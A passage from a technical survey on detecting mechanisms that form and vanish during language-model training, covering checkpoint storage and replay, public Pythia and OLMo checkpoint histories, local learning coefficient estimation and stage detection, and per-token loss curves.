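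The activations used to fit the dictionaries can take far more space than the checkpoints. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 24 layers and represents each token in each layer with 1,024 numbers. For 100 million tokens at 2 bytes per number, the activations of one layer at one checkpoint fill about 205 GB. Storing them for all 24 layers at all 154 checkpoints would take over 750 TB, while the weights of all 154 checkpoints fit in about 125 GB. It therefore makes sense to recompute activations when needed and delete them afterwards.

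Fitting one dictionary jointly to many checkpoints reduces the number of fits. *Learning to Read Out* reports 16 to 32 GPU-hours for a joint dictionary over 32 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. That dictionary describes the weights that turn the last layer's activations into logits, and those weights form a fixed table with one row per token. Dictionaries for activations need a large sample of text at every checkpoint, so this figure is not a good estimate of the compute they require.

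The number of ablation runs also grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ablating each of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model separately at all 154 checkpoints takes 22,176 test runs. Using 20 checkpoints reduces this to 2,880.

### Scanning coarsely and then refining

The simplest way to reduce the analysis is to measure a few checkpoints first, then measure more from the interesting stretches of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how attention heads come to resolve ambiguous words, analyses all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 of the 410-million-parameter model. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses fewer checkpoints late in training, when features change more slowly, and shortens fitting by starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's.

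If a measure is high at one coarse checkpoint and back at its null level at the next, a researcher can find the drop by testing the middle checkpoint between them and repeating this on the half that contains the drop. With nine saved checkpoints in between, this takes three or four tests instead of nine. The search assumes that the measure drops only once. If a capability comes and goes, like the one Wen and colleagues found in OLMo3, the search would find one drop and miss the others.

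The more serious failure is that a mechanism can form and disappear between two coarse checkpoints, leaving no sign that a closer look is needed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training, which is sensible for finding the order in which lasting skills emerge. Spread evenly over a full trillion tokens, 20 checkpoints would be about 50 billion tokens apart, which is wide enough to miss the OLMo3 capability's disappearance and return within 40 billion tokens.

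A coarse scan of the checkpoints reduces only the amount of analysis, because a finer scan still needs the intermediate weights to be on disk or recoverable by replaying training.

### Logging measurements during training

A run can compute a measure as it trains and store only the result. Scores for every attention head, accuracy on a few behavioural tests and the size of the weights in each layer are just numbers, so logging them every 100 steps takes almost no storage. Using a small set of test inputs keeps the extra computation low.

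However, a log contains only the measurements someone chose before the run. In the Mary-and-John example, a log of the logit difference between the two names would have shown the reversal but not which heads were responsible, because researchers can't ablate components without the saved weights. Logging is therefore best for deciding which checkpoints to keep.

A related option is to save a checkpoint at every step, but only within selected windows of training. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) does this to estimate how much individual training examples affected a model during a given window. The user chooses the windows, and the method stores the batch and learning rate along with the weights at each step. A mechanism that exists only outside these windows leaves no record.

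### Storing less of each checkpoint

Consecutive checkpoints are usually similar, so researchers can store one complete copy and then only the differences. Exact differences allow the weights to be recovered exactly but may not save much space, because training changes most weights a little at every step. Lossy methods save more space by rounding or dropping small changes, but it is hard to know in advance whether those changes matter to a weak mechanism. If each checkpoint is stored as its difference from the previous one, a damaged file makes every checkpoint from that point to the next complete copy unrecoverable.

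LayerCheck, a system by Sun and colleagues, saves a layer only when it has changed enough since it was last saved. At every step, it calculates each layer's average change relative to the average size of its weights and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, LayerCheck saves that layer with its optimiser state and resets the total. In fine-tuning experiments, this reduced total checkpoint size by a factor of up to 22.6, and the loss after a restart stayed within 0.54% of the loss in an uninterrupted run.

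LayerCheck rebuilds a network from the latest copy of each layer, and those copies come from different steps. This is good for crash recovery but risky for studying mechanisms. Most copies are at most a few hundred steps old, but the limit is 1,000. If the two layers of an induction circuit come from steps 5,000 and 4,200, an ablation would measure a network that never existed during training. The circuit might seem to work before it did, or seem broken when it was intact. Researchers who use such a system should also save complete checkpoints at chosen steps.

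An older approach compresses the whole trajectory. Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022), in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training*, found that many weights in image networks follow similar curves over training. They sorted the weights into a few groups and approximated each weight as

wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ·w_ref(t) + bᵢ

where w_ref is a reference weight from the same group. Each weight then needs only the two constants aᵢ and bᵢ, however many checkpoints there are. On one image network (ResNet-18), as few as two groups gave the best test accuracy.

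The method could lose a transient mechanism from every checkpoint without reducing the rebuilt network's accuracy at classifying images. It finds its groups from a random sample of 1,000 weights and assumes the sample includes every important curve. Suppose a short-lived mechanism depends on a few thousand weights that rise and fall together in a network of 11 million. The sample would probably include none or one of them, and the reconstruction would fit them all to curves of a different shape.

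### Replaying the run

A replay recovers exact weights and stores almost nothing, provided training is completely deterministic. Truong trained 20 runs of 30,000 steps each without saving any weights. Every 100 steps, the program recorded the loss, the accuracy, the size of the weights and a hash of the model's state, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the state does. Truong then selected 145 steps by a rule fixed in advance and retrained each run from its random seed, saving weights only at the selected steps. At each one, the program compared the new hash with the recorded one and stopped if they differed.

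Determinism takes some effort, because many GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Truong switched on the deterministic versions of these operations and made the program stop at any operation that lacked one. For the forked runs, Truong also picked three points, trained twice from the same checkpoint at each, and required the weights, optimiser state and logits to match bit for bit. Matching accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two runs that have diverged can have the same accuracy.

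The main drawbacks of a replay are the computation it takes and the risk that it fails. A replay from the seed can take as much computation as the original run, which is acceptable for small models. *Learning to Read Out* trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, which took about 21 hours per run on one GPU. For a run that occupied hundreds of GPUs for weeks, a complete replay is hard to justify, and the only realistic option is to start from a saved full state.

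The hash reveals a failed replay but does not repair it. A different GPU, a software update or a change in how the work is divided among machines can alter the rounding. Lablup counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, and a replay would have to reproduce the effect of every restart. Truong cites experiments in which networks were most sensitive to small disturbances early in training. An early mismatch is therefore especially damaging, because the rest of the replay may become a different training run, with different transient mechanisms.

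Truong's demonstration also used a small network, with roughly 200,000 weights. Saving all of the approximately 6,000 scanned states, including the optimiser's, would have taken less than 20 GB, so storage was not a problem. Replay would save the most money on large models, where exact determinism is hardest to achieve. Until someone demonstrates it at that scale, it is safer to treat replay as a backup for a good checkpoint schedule than as a replacement.

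### Public training histories

Many studies don't need a new training run, because several developers have published their checkpoints. Pythia remains the most convenient source. *Pythia* (2023) describes models of eight sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, whose data and intermediate checkpoints are public. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 70m*, the checkpoints are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, each in its own branch of the model's repository. *Learning to Read Out* used Pythia and OLMo2 checkpoints from there in 2026.

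*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* lists the same 154 checkpoint steps for each run. Researchers can use these runs to check whether a transient mechanism appears in every run or only in one.

The other histories vary mostly in how well they cover early training.

| Training history | Published checkpoints | Main limitation |
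|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | Pythia was trained on only about 300 billion tokens |
| Stanford's Mistral models | 609, including every 100 steps from 2,000 to 20,000 | Every 1,000 steps after that |
| OLMo2 7B | From step 150 to about 928,000 in the first stage | Few before step 1,000 |
| OLMo3 | Step 0, then from step 1,000, over three stages | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |
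| Amber (LLM360) | 360 | Numbered in order, without the training step |
| TinyLlama | From step 5,000 | Nothing from the first 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps | About 94 billion tokens between checkpoints |

The example mechanism, which lasts from step 1,500 to step 8,500, would appear in at least 66 Mistral checkpoints and no SmolLM3 checkpoints. It would appear in at most one of TinyLlama's first two checkpoints if those are 5,000 steps apart. Steps are not directly comparable between models because batch sizes differ, so a researcher should convert them to tokens before choosing which model's checkpoints to use.

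Published files can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues found that the file for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model is wrong, and they excluded every measurement that depended on it. A wrong file can make a mechanism seem to appear or vanish at a single checkpoint, which is another reason to require several successive values. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) excludes the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order. Those checkpoints may still be fine for probes and ablations, but they would be unreliable for replaying training or identifying which batch caused a change.

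Checkpoint labels need checking when a run has several stages. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 public checkpoints from two stages of training for one model from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo family. The second stage has three parts. In OLMo3, the step count restarts at each stage, so step 2,000 of the second stage comes long after step 1,000,000 of the first, and sorting the files by step alone would put them in the wrong order. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found no documented step number for the final checkpoint of one OLMo3 reinforcement-learning run, only that it came after step 1,900. The order is still clear, so that checkpoint can show that a mechanism is absent at the end, but not how many steps the mechanism took to disappear.

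## Finding candidate stages from changes in model complexity

Plotting a network's complexity over training can help researchers choose which checkpoints to study closely. Complexity here means roughly how many independent adjustments to the weights affect the current loss. This number often changes when the network replaces one way of solving a task with another, so the curve may turn or level off at that point. Researchers can plot it without knowing which mechanism they are looking for. The training loss is a poor guide because it can fall smoothly while mechanisms form and disappear.

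### Complexity as the volume of low-loss weights

The best-developed measure of this kind is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Take the weights at a checkpoint, w*, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Call their total volume V(ε). A smaller ε leaves a smaller volume, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast it shrinks:

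V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

Here c is a constant. The exact formula also has a factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/ε, but that factor changes much more slowly.

Suppose moving one weight a distance w from its current value raises the loss by w². The values that raise the loss by at most ε then span an interval of width 2√ε, which is proportional to ε^(1/2), so this weight adds 1/2 to the LLC. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the weight adds 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A network with three weights and the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has an LLC of 1, while three squared terms would give 1.5. The LLC is something like half the number of weights the network effectively uses.

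The LLC does not measure how steep the loss is around the checkpoint. Changing the loss from w² to 100w² makes the interval ten times narrower at every ε, but it changes only c, and the LLC stays at 1/2. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) therefore advises against picturing the LLC as the width of a valley.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

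Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator developed by Lau and colleagues:

LLC estimate = nβ × (mean loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The sampled weights w follow the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

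where L is the loss and γ controls how closely the samples stay around the checkpoint. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the samples can spread out without their loss rising much, and the estimate is low.

A model with a single weight shows why the formula works. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). Their mean loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2, the same answer as the volume argument.

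The usual way to draw the samples is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint's weights.
2. Draw a batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move the weights slightly towards lower loss, pull them slightly back towards the checkpoint, and add a small random change.
4. Record the batch loss and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps.
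5. Average the recorded losses over several chains, usually leaving out the first part of each, and put the result into the estimator.

With a step size η, the change at each step is

Δw = −(η/2)·[nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + random noise with variance η

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a larger regression model in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. The settings differ considerably across the three cases.

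| | Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | Regression model, Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 3 million | About 50,000 | 2.65 million |
| Chains | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 (first 1,000 discarded) | 4,000 (first 2,500 discarded) |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
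| Cost per training run | About 200 GPU-hours | Up to 72 CPU-hours | About 1 TPU-hour |

The theoretically recommended β is 1/log n, where log is the natural logarithm. But when n is large, the gradient term becomes so strong that the sampler needs tiny steps and very long chains. Hoogland and colleagues therefore set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, which gives about 21.7 for a batch of 100. This choice affects the estimates, so it is safest to compare only estimates made with the same settings.

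As a rule of thumb, the step size should be large enough for the estimate to settle within a chain, but not so large that the estimate diverges. The pull γ should be just strong enough to keep a chain from moving to a better solution. Carroll and colleagues tried many combinations of η and nβ on a few runs and checkpoints, and looked for a range in which the estimate hardly depended on η. Settings that work on the last checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so a researcher has to test them on checkpoints from throughout training.

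Plotting the running estimate against the number of sampling steps shows the main failures. If the gradient term is too strong, the estimate diverges. If η is too small, the estimate is still rising when the chain ends. If γ is too small, the chain may move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

Carroll and colleagues also checked the chains numerically with the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the mean of the first 10% of a chain with the mean of the last 50%. It suggested that most chains were far from settled, but they judged it too sensitive to trivial trends and looked at the percentage difference between the two means instead. This was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. Differences that small are probably harmless, but the chains for the final checkpoints of some runs still looked unsettled by eye,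 and those runs matter for the paper's main argument.

### From an LLC curve to stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and no other layers. The other, a regression model, received pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule that differed in every sequence, and had to predict the output for the next input.

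They placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve, on the idea that a network pauses briefly near one solution before moving to another. To find the plateaus, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. The slope passes through zero at a peak or trough, but it may never reach exactly zero where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction. They therefore also accepted points where the slope's absolute value was at a local minimum and below a threshold. The boundaries depend on this threshold, the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints. Once those are fixed, a program can find the boundaries automatically.

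The procedure gave five stages for each model. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour and structure that happened at the same time.

| Stage | Steps | Change they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use token positions |
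| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning (ICL) improves |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the context, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | ICL develops |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | ICL gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights fall to zero |
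| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Both trends continue, and the collapse of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None |

Two of these changes may reflect mechanisms that were later lost. The language model's predictions were closest to bigram frequencies around the end of LM1, when their score was only 0.3 nats (units of loss) above the lowest possible, and later moved away from them. This score measures only the model's predictions, so the bigram mechanism may have survived with its effect hidden by later mechanisms. In the regression model, ICL on unusually large inputs improved and then deteriorated, while performance on typical sequences kept improving, so tests on typical sequences alone would have missed the deterioration.

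A mechanism can begin to form before the boundary of the stage in which it becomes visible. During LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the activations before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed. A search for a mechanism's origin should therefore include the stage before that boundary.

The stages were fairly repeatable. All five language-model runs, which used different seeds, had LM1 to LM4, although three split LM5 further. All five regression runs had LR1 to LR5. LLC estimates for the language model were noisy late in training, so Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from the extra divisions.

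The plateaus are convenient places to run a broad set of behavioural tests and head measurements. Any result that is high at a plateau and back at its null level in the last checkpoint is a candidate for a mechanism that formed and then vanished. The middle of each stage is also worth testing, because a mechanism can form and vanish between two plateaus.

### Why a simple solution can lead first and lose later

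Singular learning theory also suggests a reason for a network to adopt one solution and later replace it. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights after seeing n data samples. The settings around one solution have a free energy of approximately

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is the solution's mean loss per sample and λ is its LLC. Free energy is a negative logarithm of probability, so the solution with the lower value is more likely.

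The LLC term comes from the volume of low-loss weights. After n samples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum are improbable. The remaining volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so its negative logarithm contributes λ·log n. The accuracy term grows in proportion to n, which is faster than log n, so accuracy matters more relative to complexity as the amount of data increases.

Suppose an accurate solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple solution's, but its LLC is 20 higher. Its advantage in the first term is 0.001n, and its penalty in the second is 20·log n.

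| Samples, n | Accuracy advantage | Complexity penalty | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 184 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | Simple |
| 248,000 | 248 | 248 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 276 | Accurate |

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give the general condition for the switch:

n/log n = LLC gap / loss gap

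In the example, the right-hand side is 20/0.001 = 20,000, which puts the switch near n = 248,000. Halving the loss gap to 0.0005 would move the switch to about n = 527,000. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. With 1% more samples than at the balance point, the accurate solution is about ten times as likely as the other.

This n is a Bayesian sample size, not a training step. Ordinary training follows gradients from one starting point and does not calculate probabilities over all possible weights, and nobody has established exactly how it relates to Bayesian updating. Dividing n by the batch size is therefore not a reliable way to find the training step, although it would convert 248,000 samples into about 242 steps at a batch size of 1,024. Researchers can use the formula to predict the order of solutions, but not to choose which checkpoint to examine.

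The formula also omits smaller terms, including the effect of the prior (the probabilities assigned before any data arrive). Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior could delay or remove a switch.

They tested the predicted order on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A convolutional network controlled a mouse searching for cheese on a small grid, and the cheese was often in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever the cheese was. Across 25 runs, the mean LLC was about 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. The LLC rose sharply at each switch, as the theory predicts.

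The corner-seeking policy was transient, and with some settings the network skipped it and went directly from the first policy to the third. The LLC drifted down during the last phase, although the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to simpler internal representations of the same policy. A falling LLC can therefore reflect reorganisation without any loss of behaviour.

### The transient ridge experiment

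Carroll and colleagues used the free-energy trade-off to explain why a general solution appeared and a specialised one later replaced it. Their transformers learned linear regression from context. Each sequence contained 16 input-output pairs, and each input x was a vector of eight numbers. The outputs followed the rule y = t·x plus noise, where the vector t, called the task, stayed the same throughout a sequence. For each training run, they fixed a set of M tasks in advance, where M is the task diversity, and picked one at random for each sequence.

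A network can predict the outputs in two main ways. Ridge regression estimates t from the earlier pairs alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

X contains the earlier inputs, Y the earlier outputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. This method also works on tasks the network has never seen. The other method memorises the M training tasks and averages them, giving task t_m a weight proportional to

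exp(−(sum of squared errors of t_m on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²)

The memorising method gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but it does worse on new tasks. Both methods use the context, so the model changes from one kind of ICL to another rather than switching to in-weights learning.

The main model had two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters. Carroll and colleagues trained it for 150,000 steps at each of 24 task diversities, which ranged from one task to 32,768 tasks and then an unlimited supply of new ones. They kept 2,203 checkpoints from every run, some spaced evenly and others logarithmically, and measured each checkpoint's loss on new tasks.

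Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up behaving like the memorising method, while those trained on 362 or more ended up behaving like ridge regression. The full transient appeared with 16 to 128 tasks. Loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. The loss was lowest at about step 2,570 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. Runs with 6 or 8 tasks showed a partial dip, and runs with 182 or 256 showed a partial rise. Panwar and colleagues had already observed this reversal in 2024.

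#### Following the outputs with trajectory PCA

Loss on new tasks reveals the transient only if someone thinks to test new tasks. Carroll and colleagues therefore also used joint trajectory principal component analysis (PCA) to look for the main patterns of change in the networks' outputs. They included one common task in every training set and generated 512 test sequences from it. Each checkpoint produced 16 predictions per sequence, or 8,192 numbers in all. They put these numbers into one table, with a row for each checkpoint of every run, and used PCA to find the directions in which the rows varied most. Each training run becomes a curve when plotted along the first two directions.

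Those two directions explained 27.5% of the variance. The first mostly followed general progress on the common task. The second corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, even though Carroll and colleagues had not included either ideal method in the PCA. At low task diversity, the curves went directly to the memorising solution, but at intermediate diversity they first bent towards ridge regression, more strongly as the number of tasks increased. The transient was therefore visible on familiar tasks too, mainly in the third to fifth predictions of a sequence, where the two methods' predictions still differ.

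A bend in such a plot does not prove that the network changed direction in a meaningful way, because PCA of a random walk also produces smooth, looping curves. Carroll and colleagues trusted the bend in their plot because it coincided with the reversal in loss on new tasks. The curves also depend on the choice of checkpoints. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone gave curves similar to those from the full set, but evenly spaced ones alone gave fairly different curves. When searching for candidate stages, a bend in trajectory PCA is a good reason to run an independent test at that checkpoint.

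#### How well the trade-off explains it

The explanation depends on how loss and complexity change with task diversity. With few tasks, memorisation is more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. With more tasks, memorisation is still more accurate but is now more complex, so ridge regression should dominate early in training before memorisation replaces it. With very many tasks, memorisation is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so ridge regression should last much longer.

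The measured losses fit this account, because the gap between the two ideal methods narrowed as task diversity grew. Carroll and colleagues also compared the complexity of networks that finished training as ridge regression with that of networks that finished as memorisers. The memorisers' LLC increased with the number of tasks and passed the ridge networks' LLC around the task diversity at which the transient began. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, the memorisers' LLC stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, and the sampling chains for some memorisers had not settled.

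For their main argument, they inferred the complexity of the transient solution from these other fully trained runs instead of measuring it while ridge-like behaviour was present. In an appendix, they also estimated the LLC throughout training, with mixed results. At some of the lower diversities in the transient range, the LLC rose around the turning point, as expected if the model was moving to a more complex solution. At higher diversities, the rise was weaker or absent, possibly because it was hidden by a fall in the LLC that occurred in all the runs at about the same time.

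The trade-off explains the runs that never left ridge regression less well. If training followed Bayesian inference exactly, the networks should eventually adopt the more accurate solution at every finite task diversity. These networks may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, needed more training, or become less able to change. Carroll and colleagues did not determine which explanation is correct. Their study supports the order of solutions that the trade-off predicts, but it is weaker evidence that the trade-off drives training.

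### Other measures of complexity

Many older measures use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a checkpoint. Its largest eigenvalues correspond to the most sharply curved directions, so they give little information about the flat directions that lower the LLC. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues marked only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC kept rising.

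Hoogland and colleagues also cite earlier work on a language model whose attention heads came to follow grammatical structure. Two complexity measures spiked when this happened: the Fisher information, which reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and the intrinsic dimension of its embeddings, which is the number of directions in which they really vary.

Another approach measures the compressed size of the network's weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2024) uses lossy compression, which discards details of the weights that the network doesn't need. In networks that grokked, the compressed size rose while they memorised the training set and fell when they began to generalise. Memorisation is the transient mechanism in this case, and the peak in compressed size shows roughly when to look for it.

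Unlike the LLC, compression can be used at any checkpoint, even if the weights haven't settled near a minimum. However, the result depends on the compression method, and a better method could give a smaller file for the same network. The fall in complexity during grokking is also hard to explain with the simple free-energy account. The memorising and generalising solutions have almost the same training loss, so if only the two main terms of the free energy mattered, the simpler solution should have been favoured from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms could in principle explain the discrepancy.

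*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes using a hidden Markov model to divide a training run into phases based on several metrics. A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence of measurements comes from a system moving between a few unobserved states. This method could detect a change that alters another metric but leaves overall complexity unaffected. The phases it finds depend on which metrics the researcher includes.

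### Limits of complexity curves, and some replies

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Most checkpoints are not at one, since training is still lowering the loss. A sampler that starts from such a checkpoint might drift away from it towards lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint, γ, was strong enough, and earlier studies also got sensible results away from minima. There is no theory of why this works. A researcher can at least repeat the estimates with different values of γ and distrust any bump that appears with only one.

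A more serious problem is that the LLC is a single number for the whole network. If a mechanism that contributes 15 to the LLC disappears while another with the same contribution forms, the curve may not move. Opposing changes elsewhere in the network can hide even a large mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of ICL, to show up clearly. A smooth stretch of the LLC curve is therefore weak evidence that no mechanism was replaced.

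Refined LLCs partly solve this. They vary only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, or measure the loss on only one kind of data. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied them to the heads of a two-layer transformer and found that heads with the same function had curves of similar shape. They also discovered a circuit for common combinations of tokens without specifying it in advance. If one mechanism replaces another of equal complexity in a different head, the two heads' curves should change in opposite directions, although a swap within one head could still be invisible. The method takes a lot of compute, and so far researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

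After finding a stage boundary, researchers still need to test behaviour and individual components at the relevant checkpoints to identify the mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in stages LM5 or LR5, and they could not explain why the LLC fell during LM3. They also chose their behavioural and structural measures partly from earlier work on similar models, which makes known mechanisms easier to find than unknown ones. Complexity and structure changed at roughly the same time, but no one has shown that one change caused the other.

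According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. The published studies detected stages after training and matched them to events. This matters little when searching a finished training history, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to use the LLC during a run to decide which checkpoints to save, because any unsaved weights from before a plateau are gone by the time the plateau is recognisable.

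The evidence also comes from small networks. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed for estimation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, their full language-model analysis would take more than 10,000 GPU-hours on a model with 160 million parameters. They used fewer chains for their own additional runs, which reduced the compute to about 2 TPU-hours. This reduced analysis would take about 110 TPU-hours on the larger model. Many research groups have access to that much compute, but the estimates would be noisier, and faint changes in complexity would be harder to detect.

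## Splitting the training loss to expose hidden rises and falls

The training loss is an average over many examples, so it can keep falling while the network gets worse at some of them. In the hypothetical training run below, 90% of the tokens belong to group A and 10% to group B.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on group A | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
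| Loss on group B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Average loss | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 2.10 |

Something halved the loss on group B by checkpoint 2 and had stopped helping by checkpoint 4, but the average loss fell throughout. Group A has nine times as many tokens, so the average keeps falling as long as the loss on group B rises less than nine times as fast as the loss on group A falls.

Researchers can split the loss by example, by direction of movement in the weights, or by mechanism. Splitting by example takes the least work because it requires only the outputs of each checkpoint. Splitting by direction also requires gradients. Splitting by mechanism usually takes the most work because someone must first work out how part of the network computes its answers.

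### Loss curves for individual tokens

To get a loss curve for every token, a researcher runs each checkpoint on the same held-out text and stores each token's loss. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* does this for one million tokens in five training runs of a 124-million-parameter language model. The tokens came from 100,000 sequences of 128 tokens, so every checkpoint had to process 12.8 million tokens. By the usual estimate that training on a token takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, evaluating one run's 222 checkpoints took about 3% of the compute used to train it.

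The paper fits a smooth curve to each token's loss and adds up its rises, a total called forgettability. Finding a vanished mechanism also requires checking whether the loss came back down. A loss that goes from 8 to 3, up to 6 and back to 3 has a forgettability of 3, and so does one that goes from 8 to 3 and ends at 6. Subtracting the curve's lowest point from its final value gives 0 for the first token and 3 for the second, so only the second is a candidate for a vanished mechanism.

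Many of the rises were not random noise. Forgettability scores correlated at 0.79 between runs, although each run had its own initialisation and data order. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. An unlucky batch can't explain a rise that happens in all five runs.

Some of the rises probably occurred because the models' predictions went through a series of simple stages. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. Their predictions most resembled individual token frequencies at around step 1,000, and then successively the frequencies of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences. A model that relies only on the previous token will do well when the usual next token follows, even if the wider context makes that token unlikely. Its loss on such a token should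 rise once it starts using more of the context.

Rises in loss also occur in much larger models. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from a chosen checkpoint to the end of training, and counted a significant upward slope as forgetting. Models of every size had tokens whose perplexity fell early and rose after the first 10% of training. In larger models, the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model had forgotten rose in perplexity and then fell again. Forgetting that seems permanent in a small model may therefore be temporary in a larger one.

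Fitting a straight line is a poor test for a transient, because a fall followed by an equal rise can have a slope near zero. The criteria Xia and colleagues used also left about 40% of tokens unclassified, including those that fluctuated most. The researchers found it hard to say what the forgotten tokens had in common.

They had more success with artificial text, which they generated by choosing words that the 125-million-parameter model considered more likely than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great." The 1.3-billion-parameter model got better at predicting these texts early in training and then got worse, while the smallest model kept improving. The rise in loss was a good sign here, since the texts were implausible. A rise shows that the network's predictions have changed, which doesn't necessarily mean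 it has lost anything useful.

#### Fitting and grouping the curves

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked individual tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the change in a token's loss happened in a single step, which they described with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Different tokens took this step at different times, so the average fell smoothly. They allowed the step to go up as well as down, but one sigmoid can't do both. To look for transients, a researcher could fit two (an extension that the paper does not test):

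ℓ(t) ≈ c − Δ₁·σ(k₁(t − τ₁)) + Δ₂·σ(k₂(t − τ₂))

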